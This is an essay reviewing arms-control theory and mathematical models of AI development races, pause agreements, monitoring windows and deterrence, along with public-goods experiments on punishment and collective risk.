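Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a government's own software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a rival's. Some safety goods look harmless by comparison, such as a method for stopping a model from deceiving its operators, but a safer model is also more useful. Better protection for model weights threatens nobody's territory, but an intelligence agency that has been stealing a rival's weights would not want the rival to have it.

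Even with better information, states would still have reasons to arm. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), James Fearon models states that have no mistaken fears about each other's ambitions. The money a state spends on deterrence makes peace less valuable to it compared with fighting. Its neighbour then has to arm more to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the neighbour as well. States can agree to arm less, but they must keep enough arms that neither would rather attack.

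Charles Glaser's *Realists as Optimists* (1994) uses realist premises to challenge realism's pessimism about cooperation. A state that relies on itself should choose whatever makes it most secure, which may be cooperation. It could lose an arms race, and even if it won, it might face an adversary made more dangerous by fear. Restraint can also show that a state does not seek conquest, if a would-be conqueror would be unwilling to accept the same limits. In AI, a government that convinces its rival that second place means subjugation gives the rival a reason to skip safety tests, and would itself have to live with any resulting accidents. A 2024 blog post fairly criticizes Glaser for never saying what such cooperation would look like as an institution. His argument shows that a selfish state might want an agreement, but it does not explain how two such states would check each other's compliance.

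### The price of proof

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspections can reveal too much. Two states that kept the same balance of power without paying for the weapons would both be richer, and each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect it. But an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

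In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. The deal rewards the first state for holding back, and cheating forfeits the reward if the watcher catches it or if the weapon is finished and becomes known. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the state complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − c

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects one that has not yet succeeded, S is the reward, G is the value of the finished weapon and c is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.2, S is 12, G is 40 and c is 1, the temptation on the right side is 7 and the left side is 2.4 + 9.6τ, so the watcher needs at least a 48% chance of detection. If spies and satellites provide that much, the two can make a deal without inspections. If they provide only 20%, the state has to allow inspections.

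That sets the minimum level of inspection, a 48% chance of detection. The maximum is the point at which the inspecting side learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that point comes at a 40% chance of detection, no agreement is possible, even though both sides want one. If redesigned inspections raise that point to 60%, any level between 48% and 60% will work.

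Coe and Vaynman find the problem in three very different settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because commercial factories could switch to making bombers and only intrusive inspections would have shown whether they had. The British Admiralty opposed inspections because Britain's own stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it was relying on keeping this secret. It also feared that inspections would make France stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

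Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s to protect Saddam Hussein's security. The agency that had hidden Iraq's banned weapons also guarded him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refuses to open its AI data centres might likewise be hiding only its weaknesses.

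The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the hopeful case. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed inspectors into a single missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Both sides knew some cheating might slip through but decided they would catch enough of it.

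The three cases come from arms races that make up about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how important the races were, not how many of them the trade-off caused. Domestic politics and belief in nuclear superiority also blocked agreements, though Coe and Vaynman treat these as secondary. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, and AI seems to fall between the two. A large data centre is hard to hide, like a battleship, because of its power supply. What runs inside is more like the output of an aircraft factory, since an inspector close enough to see it might also see the weights, the training methods and the military customers.

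*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control agreements are hardest to reach for technologies whose military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and which are also used throughout the economy, because the inspections needed would expose too much. AI is close to the worst case on both counts. Still, according to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control agreements between adversaries possible.

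### What allies pay for and what they get

Even allies, who spy on each other less and expect no attack from each other, may not share the costs of a common good fairly. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) used Olson's point about large members paying for small ones to analyse NATO, and showed that joining an alliance can lead a small country to buy less defence than it would alone. Suppose a unit of defence costs 4.5. A large country values its first unit at 10, its second at 9, and so on, so it would buy six units on its own. A small country values its first unit at 5 and its second at 4, so it would buy one. Once they are allies, each benefits from the other's forces. The large country still wants six units in total, and with those six available, the small country has no reason to buy any.

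Real allies are less extreme, because a country that gets free protection is in effect richer and spends some of the difference on defence, but larger members still spend disproportionately more. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures, the United States had 60% of NATO's combined output and paid about 71% of the alliance's military spending. They attributed this to each government following its own interest, not to American virtue or European laziness.

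Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7%, but it was fighting colonial wars in Africa, a purpose its allies did not share. Critics of the theory emphasise such private benefits, which may explain why some members seem to overpay. They argue, according to a summary on E-IR, an international relations website, that a big spender also gains influence over its allies, orders for its own arms industry and forces it can use elsewhere.

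AI testing does not fit well with Olson and Zeckhauser's theory that larger allies bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The United States has far more at stake than Britain and is home to most of the companies, yet Britain spends far more on its testing institute. Britain may be spending for benefits it does not have to share, since a government with skilled testers has something to offer developers in return for early access to their models. Olson and Zeckhauser also noted that the imbalance can disappear when people are frightened enough. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as large numbers of American forces joined. A severe AI incident might similarly affect what allies are willing to spend.

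In a 1991 article on unequal alliances, James Morrow argued that the weaker state receives security and gives up autonomy in exchange, for example by hosting bases or following the stronger state's foreign policy. Because the two states want different things, he argued, such alliances are easier to form and last longer than alliances between equals who both want protection. Most AI partnerships between the United States and its allies are also unequal. The American side has the models and the chips, while its allies can offer customers, sites for data centres, specialised suppliers and support for export controls.

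Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) argues that an ally fears both abandonment, when its partner fails to help, and entrapment, when its partner drags it into a conflict it doesn't care about. Easing one fear tends to aggravate the other, because a partner that feels sure of support may take more risks. The Netherlands experienced a mild form of entrapment when it restricted sales of its chipmaking machines to China under American pressure. A country whose hospitals and cyber defences rely on American AI models risks abandonment if Washington or a company cuts off access, and the more it depends on those models, the harder it is for that country to object to how they are tested.

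### Deal by deal

In the transactional view, allies cooperate while each gets a fair return, and either may leave when it doesn't. American policy moved a long way in this direction in 2025. In May, the United States agreed in outline to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips, and the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as their own and to tighten rules against passing the technology on. At the NATO summit in The Hague in June, after years of American complaints, the allies promised to spend 5% of national income on defence and related items by 2035. The US *National Security Strategy* published in December offered better commercial terms, technology sharing and arms purchases to countries that do more for their region's security and align their export controls with America's.

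Rivals can trade this way too, without having to trust each other for long. In October 2025 China suspended new controls on rare earth exports, and the United States suspended a rule that widened its technology restrictions on Chinese companies, each for one year.

In *The End of the Long American Century* (2025), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that a country which uses its partners' dependence to extract concessions may win in the short run, but weakens the relationships that made it powerful. Linking issues also means that a quarrel over one can end cooperation on the others. In March 2025, days after a public argument between the two countries' presidents, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It resumed about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. The pressure worked quickly, but an ally that relies on American warnings about AI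 incidents would see that those warnings could also be withheld in a dispute over something else.

Some safety goods suit transactional exchange. A developer can give a foreign institute access to a model for a month and receive a report on its weaknesses in return. Each side can see whether it got what it was promised, and can decline to repeat the exchange if it didn't. They can also trade test results, as long as the recipient can rerun the test.

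Warnings are a harder case, because most of the time the recipient receives nothing. Suppose a partner has a serious incident in one month out of ten. If it reports every incident, a month without a warning is safe. If it reports only half, there is still about a 5% chance that an incident occurred in a month without a warning, and the recipient cannot tell which kind of partner it has. A government might hide an incident that embarrasses it, or exaggerate one to persuade its rival to slow down. Paying for each warning would give it a reason to invent some.

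Long-term restraint is even harder to secure through a series of short deals. Two states could agree to hold back for three months at a time, compensating each other at every renewal. Small steps limit the damage from a breach, as Axelrod and Keohane argued, but three months of restraint achieve little if the dangerous system appears in the fourth. A party that expects the next renewal to fail also has a reason to start preparing early, in secret. Short deals can add up to long-term restraint only if both sides expect them to continue, which means relying on more than the current deal.

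### Bargaining for something that lasts

A good transactionalist reply is that states can also bargain for durability. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) adopts the realist picture of states as rational egoists and argues that they would still build institutions, because permanent rules and staff make it easier to reach agreements and detect cheating, and make a bad reputation more damaging. For example, two governments that have already agreed on what counts as a reportable AI incident don't have to argue about it during one.

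Mearsheimer objects that institutionalist theory addresses only cheating, ignores relative gains, and was designed for economic matters rather than security. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, ask why governments spend so much on institutions that supposedly make no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation, that American policymakers are ideologically hostile to realism, is hard to reconcile with a theory in which states think strategically about survival. Ruggie (1995) adds that after 1945 American leaders deliberately pursued the United Nations, NATO and European unification against the advice of realists at the time. This suggests that a powerful state may find such institutions worth paying for, though it doesn't prove that they kept the peace.

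A transactional government has a selfish reason to make its promises hard to break, because allies will give more for a promise they trust. Suppose an ally would receive protection worth 10 a year for ten years. If it is certain the arrangement will last, it should be willing to give up to 100 in return. If it thinks there is a 20% chance each year that its partner will leave for good, the same promise is worth about 45. With a 5% chance it is worth about 80. A government known for reopening its deals may therefore get less than half as much for the same promise.

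Governments can make commitments harder to abandon by agreeing on long notice periods, handing over deposits that they lose if they leave, or writing the commitments into domestic law. In December 2023 the US Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Such a law can keep a country in an alliance, but it cannot make a president send troops or pass on an embarrassing warning in time. For AI incidents, the parties might get further by negotiating procedures than by exchanging promises. For example, they could agree that certain security logs go to both sides automatically, before any official can decide whether to share them. Coe and Vaynman's problem would then arise again, because the logs would have to reveal the incident and very little else.

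## Mathematical models of AI races and agreements to slow down

Coe and Vaynman's model treats a weapon as equally dangerous at every inspection, but AI changes while the parties are still bargaining. Systems become more capable, safety research catches up or falls behind, and new chips keep arriving even if nobody uses them for training. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have modelled such races since at least 2013, and the most detailed models date from 2026. Nearly all the numbers in them are illustrative, so the models cannot predict how long a real agreement would last. They are more useful for identifying which facts an agreement would depend on.

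### Races in which everyone chooses once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

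If two teams race with maximum capability μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each reduces its safety level s until the harm from any further risk would equal the benefit of a better chance of winning. With n teams, this happens at s = μ/(en). For these two teams s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity is halved, both teams choose full safety. With five teams and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 80%.

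When both teams can see both capabilities, the stronger team wins, but it has to cut safety to keep the weaker one from overtaking it, and it cuts most when the gap is small. The risk rises from 50% to 67%. With half as much enmity, it rises from zero to 42%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology. They found that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

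In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can sometimes persuade the lagging state to hold back by sharing other discoveries, and the agreement needs no outside enforcement. But when technological supremacy is very valuable, this works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

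### Two firms and a moving safety line

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses only once, so the teams cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh study when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. They wrote the paper in September 2026, the month Anthropic's chief executive proposed pacing frontier AI development.

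Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of all its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once it is above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one firm crossed the level. Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

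Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2, g is 0.5 and time runs in years. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β, or 10% a year. If both move at the speed of safety, profits grow by half that. Suppose too that the danger above the line is a constant λ a year, however far above it the firms are. A stream of profits that grows at one rate and loses value at a discount rate r is worth 1 divided by the difference, in multiples of current yearly profit. A yearly risk of losing everything works like extra discounting. Starting level with each other on the safety line, the firms therefore compare

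pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is at least as good when the number under its fraction is no larger, so

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

and therefore

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing, here 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so both do better by pacing if the yearly danger is at least 5%. The discount rate drops out when the danger is constant, so patient and impatient firms would agree on this threshold. If the danger grows with the distance above the line, more patient firms have more reason to pace, because the worst years come later.

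Below 5%, no promise to slow down can last. A firm that races always gets at least the payoff it would get if both firms raced, because its rival can do no more than race too, which limits how much the rival can add to the danger or reduce the firm's profits.

Between 5% and a higher cutoff of (1 − g)α, which is 15% here, both pacing and racing are stable. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. If two firms are level and one races, its system determines the danger to both, so the other firm would lose ground by slowing down without becoming any safer.

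Above 15%, permanent racing is no longer stable. A firm with a small lead can wait at the safety line until its rival catches up. It gives up 15 points of growth while it waits, but neither firm is in danger, so the leader gains by waiting even if it knows the rival will never slow down.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because firms give up less growth by slowing to the speed of safety research. Restraint is harder when firms start late. Suppose the danger is 8%, the discount rate is 20%, and the two firms are tied and already above the line. They will pause if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they lose more by pausing than they gain, so both keep racing.

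In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their profits. At a danger of 3% a year they would race, and over ten years the public would face a 26% chance of a catastrophe in which profits might be the smallest loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the social damage into account. Firms left to themselves might also settle on something less safe than pacing. At 8% in this example, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, if each trusts the other to give it a turn later. The model therefore gives only limited support to voluntary pacing, which can work in the middle range of danger, where firms need to coordinate. Below that range, only somebody outside the industry could slow them down.

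### AI systems that rivals cannot see

Developers use new AI systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a fixed lag between a firm building a capability and deploying it, which is when its rival can first see it. A firm that breaks its promise can run at full speed during the lag while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. If safety moves at half speed, a one-year lag gives the cheating firm a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. It keeps that lead permanently because both firms run equally fast after the rival finds out.

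How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the danger. These are the results for the same example, with a discount rate of 20%:

| Yearly danger above the safety line | Stable outcomes if firms see each other's work | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Racing | None |
| 5.5% | Racing or pacing | 4 months |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 8 months |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | 2.2 years |
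| 10% | Racing or pacing | 4 years |
| Over 15% | Pacing | Any |

Hidden work does the most damage when the danger is only slightly above the level at which pacing is worthwhile, because a few months of secrecy are then enough to undo the restraint. If there is any lag before hidden work is discovered, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten this lag by reporting on systems before their release.

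This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding because the two models make different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues' teams have no agreement and cannot respond to each other, so knowledge only helps the front-runner work out how much safety it has to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have an agreement to protect, and they can use knowledge to decide when to retaliate. An evaluator that reported how close two companies were could therefore reduce safety if the companies had no agreement.

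*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they also cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will quit. An agreement that lets the parties resume development is probably easier to start, since whoever stops first has less to lose.

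### A pause in which the response window shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) analyses a further problem for states that agree to stop development completely. Its example draws on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

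In Gan's model of two countries, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader, and the spread of ideas closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The follower gains less from these ideas as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has those 12 months to respond.

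The window shrinks during the pause, even though the visible gap stays the same, because computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone trains new systems with it. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and moves faster, so it needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out unanswered gets 3.2, and the one left waiting gets 0.6. If the monitors catch the cheat in time, its rival restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating does not pay when

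3.2 × (chance of escaping) + 1.0 × (chance of being caught) ≤ 2.5

so the monitors need a 32% chance of catching it within the window. If they produce findings at a rate of m a month, their chance over w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and reaching 32% takes mw = 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating raises it by 1.5, so each country will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/m, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept the amount of monitoring required.

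| Gan's example, with this change | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | Never |
| Two months' delay before a rival can restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Countries equal in every respect, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
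| Follower with as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind | Never |

By month 31.8 of the 36-month pause in the example, the scheduled restart is too close for a secret programme to catch up first, so the agreement does not break down at that point. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, which raises what both sides gain and weakens the temptation to cheat. Low monitoring costs matter most when the two sides are nearly equal. If monitoring cost half as much, even the agreement in the last row of the table could start.

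Gan invented the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and says that no evidence guides some of them. The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. His game puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if both sides race and 10% if both pause, while the scenario he borrowed implies 80% and about 2%. With the scenario's figures, restarting the race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would rather stay paused even if its rival broke out. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring helps. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4, whereas the scenario's pause lasts 60 months.

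The cost of monitoring covers only resources such as staff and equipment. It leaves out the risk that transparency poses to each side's security, which Coe and Vaynman thought was the main reason arms control is rare. Including this risk would probably bring the end date forward, because the countries need about 70% more monitoring at month 18 than at the start, and inspectors are likely to learn more about each side's defences as their work expands.

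Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but the mechanism implies one remedy. If the agreement also stopped both sides from adding chips, a secret programme would take as long to catch up in the third year as in the first. This would restrict hardware that hospitals and banks also want, and it would not prevent better algorithms, which a few researchers could develop without many chips.

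Gan's estimates of how much a pause reduces risk depend on what happens after the first country reaches the most advanced AI. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 7% if that country somehow also ends the danger from the other country's systems. If the other country goes on to reach the same level, the pause lowers the chance from 99% to 79%.

### Rivalry with and without a disaster

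Gan assumes that each state would race if nobody monitored it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a state might stop out of plain self-interest. Two states choose once between racing for superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost every economically relevant domain, and pausing. If a racing state wins, it loses control of its system 15% of the time. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

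C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

where s is the safety of a racing state (0.85), B is the boost in speed from racing, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The boost is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

For evenly matched states with a winner's advantage of W = 1 and uncertainty of σ = 0.1, both race if loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds they face a stag hunt, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9, and doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

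Two unequal rivals can fail to pause together. If the leader would win 90% of the time on equal terms, it pauses once C reaches about 1, whatever its rival does. The laggard pauses only once C reaches 3.7, even if the leader has already paused. At C = 2, therefore, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. The leader may need to offer the state behind it something in return for pausing, as in *The IAEA Solution*.

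In this model, states that pause still win or lose the race, with the same chances as two racing states but without any risk. The choice is therefore between building superintelligence recklessly and building it with perfect safety. A ban that kept anyone from winning would have to meet a different threshold. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government considers the danger greater than the value of winning.

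Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the opposite conclusion from a much shorter formula. A state's security is

U = m_i − ψm_j

where m_i is its own AI capability, m_j is its rival's and ψ is the strength of the rivalry. A state that slows down to work on safety loses security if its rival keeps going. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, conclude that every state will cut safety to the minimum, and extend the argument to competing laboratories. Their remedy is a coalition of democracies that would admit AI services to its markets only if they met verifiable safety standards.

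In this formula, a state races however strong the rivalry is, because its own capability counts in full whether ψ is 0.1 or 10. When ψ is below 1, the formula by itself is not a prisoner's dilemma. If both states slow down by 10 units, each loses 10 and regains only 10ψ, so both are worse off than if they had raced. For these values of ψ, the dilemma appears only when the states also care about avoiding a disaster, which the formula does not include.

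Grieco's formula for relative gains, U = V − k(W − V), is a rescaled version of the same formula. Dividing it by 1 + k gives V − [k/(1 + k)]W, so ψ is k/(1 + k), which stays below 1 however suspicious the state is. On a logarithmic scale, profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model also have this form, with ψ equal to β/α, or two thirds in the example above. Their firms are therefore rivals in the same sense, but they can still restrain themselves because a disaster would hit them both and because each can respond to what the other does.

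In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the prisoner's dilemma model of AI races. They argue that racing sacrifices safety for speed, that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that it makes an opponent more likely to race as well. If the last claim is right, a government that cites a rival to justify racing may be provoking that rival to race.

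### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In Gan's model, the leader can only respond to a breach by racing again, which is a weak threat if racing is nearly suicidal. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI could sabotage the rival's project by hacking its training runs or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. If every great power expects this, none gains much from racing for dominance. The three compare this arrangement to nuclear deterrence and call it mutual assured AI malfunction. As Fudenberg and Koh note, the AI Futures Project also describes American and Chinese cooperation that rests on such threats.

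The idea is attractive because it requires no treaty and very little trust, and because a government that would never restart a deadly race might well disable a computer cluster.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear launch is obvious, but progress towards a decisive lead in AI is gradual, so rivals may disagree about when someone has gained one, or notice too late. A developer can copy its model weights and spread its work over many sites, so that sabotage only delays it. An attack on a data centre could also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. States that expect sabotage have a reason to hide and bury their computers, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

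Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how much the reliability of a punishment matters. If sabotage always works and leaves the cheating state with 0.6, the payoff of a state that waits while its rival advances, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls only from 32% to 27%. If sabotage fails half the time and the breakout succeeds in those cases, the chance needed rises to 54%. In this example, a harsh punishment that fails half the time is therefore a worse deterrent than a mild one that always works. *Against racing to AGI* also points out that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary.

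### Whose disaster and whose lead

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from different assumptions about who suffers when something goes wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) models how safe and unsafe habits spread among competing developers, with the risk falling only on those who skip the precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also gave its participants private risks.

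If crossing the safety line in Fudenberg and Koh's example endangered only the firm that did it, racing would add 15 points to that firm's growth and expose it to the danger λ, whatever its rival did. A firm choosing once and for all would race if λ were below 15% and pace if it were above. A careful firm could keep itself safe by pacing, and strict liability might be enough to make the others careful too. When the disaster is shared, a firm level with a racing rival cannot make itself safe, however much growth it gives up. People who think mainly of faulty products and leaked data will therefore see less need for agreements between rivals than people who think of an AI system that nobody can stop.

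Hidden progress affects states and firms in the same way, but states have less time to spare. At the end of Gan's main example, the response window is just under seven months. If a government learned about its rival's new systems only when they were released, six months after they were developed, it would have less than one month left to act.

States may also care more than companies about who is ahead. When firms pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader holds back until the follower catches up. A company may accept this because it still earns profits alongside an equal competitor. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government that sees its lead as a matter of survival is unlikely to give it up. Gan's pause avoids this problem by keeping the gap fixed.

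A government cannot assume that rules making its own companies safer will also make the world safer. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% when there is no foreign rival. When a foreign rival is also racing, the same ceiling raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and gives the less careful follower time to catch up.

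## Experiments, simulations and surveys

The states in Gan's model and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's always follow their incentives. People often don't, and economists have measured how much their behavior differs by paying volunteers to play small versions of these games. Some results are encouraging, because people will give up their own money to punish a free rider even when they gain nothing by it. Others are less encouraging, especially those from games in which the players don't know exactly where the danger begins, as is the case with AI.

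### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, divided 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens for each token invested. Each invested token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the student who invested it, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

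Each student played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment, in which they saw what the others in their group had contributed and could then assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Purely selfish students would never pay to punish anyone, so nobody would fear punishment and nobody would contribute.

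In groups that stayed together, the average contribution was 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. When a computer reshuffled the groups every round, the averages were 3.7 and 11.5. The difference was largest in the tenth and last round, when 82.5% of students in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens if punishment was possible, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing if it wasn't.

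Mild penalties can be enough to make free riding unprofitable. If all four students contribute everything, each earns 32. A student who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44. If each of the three then spends 1 token on a single punishment point, the free rider loses 30% and ends up with 30.8, less than the 32 from full cooperation. The actual penalties were often much harsher. In fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average.

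Barrett expected states to forgive an offender when punishing it would hurt them too. The students punished people they would almost certainly never meet again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger. But punishment was easier in the laboratory. Everyone could see contributions, whereas a company can hide a training run for months. The students also never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge, while a state that imposes sanctions has to expect retaliation. And the experimenters supplied a penalty system, which most groups in *Learning from regulatory failure* never set up for themselves.

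### A target that everyone must reach

A free rider in Fehr and Gächter's game reduces everyone's earnings a little, whereas *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) models a catastrophe in which everyone could lose everything. Six players got €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew in advance.

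Ten groups played at each of three risk levels. Five reached the target when the chance of losing everything was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. If a group reached the target by sharing the cost equally, each player paid €20 and kept €20. If nobody contributed, each player could expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worth the cost only at 90%, and half of the groups still narrowly missed it. Governments that disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may also disagree about whether restraint is worthwhile.

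Groups with unequal members find the target harder to reach. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a version of the game by Tavoni and colleagues in which the computer made three of the six players give the maximum for three rounds. The other three gave nothing, which left them richer. Once the players could choose for themselves, the richer ones kept giving much less than the others. Groups did far better when players could announce how much they intended to give. The announcements weren't binding, but they let rich players signal that they would make up the difference, and the poor players believed them.

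*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication also helped groups from different cultures. Communication had no effect on committed free riders, but it kept cooperative players contributing when their group fell behind. In a group of six, generous players can sometimes make up for a free rider. The United States and China could not make up for each other's violations of an agreement not to build a dangerous system, because a single violation would break it.

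### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in Milinski and colleagues' game knew that raising €120 would avert the danger. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg showed that cooperation depends heavily on this knowledge. Almost all groups could be expected to avoid the danger point when they knew where it was, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about how bad the damage would be made little difference.

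Barrett and Dannenberg used groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive chips at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. An expensive chip paid the group €0.50 in total, so it was worth buying only to prevent that loss.

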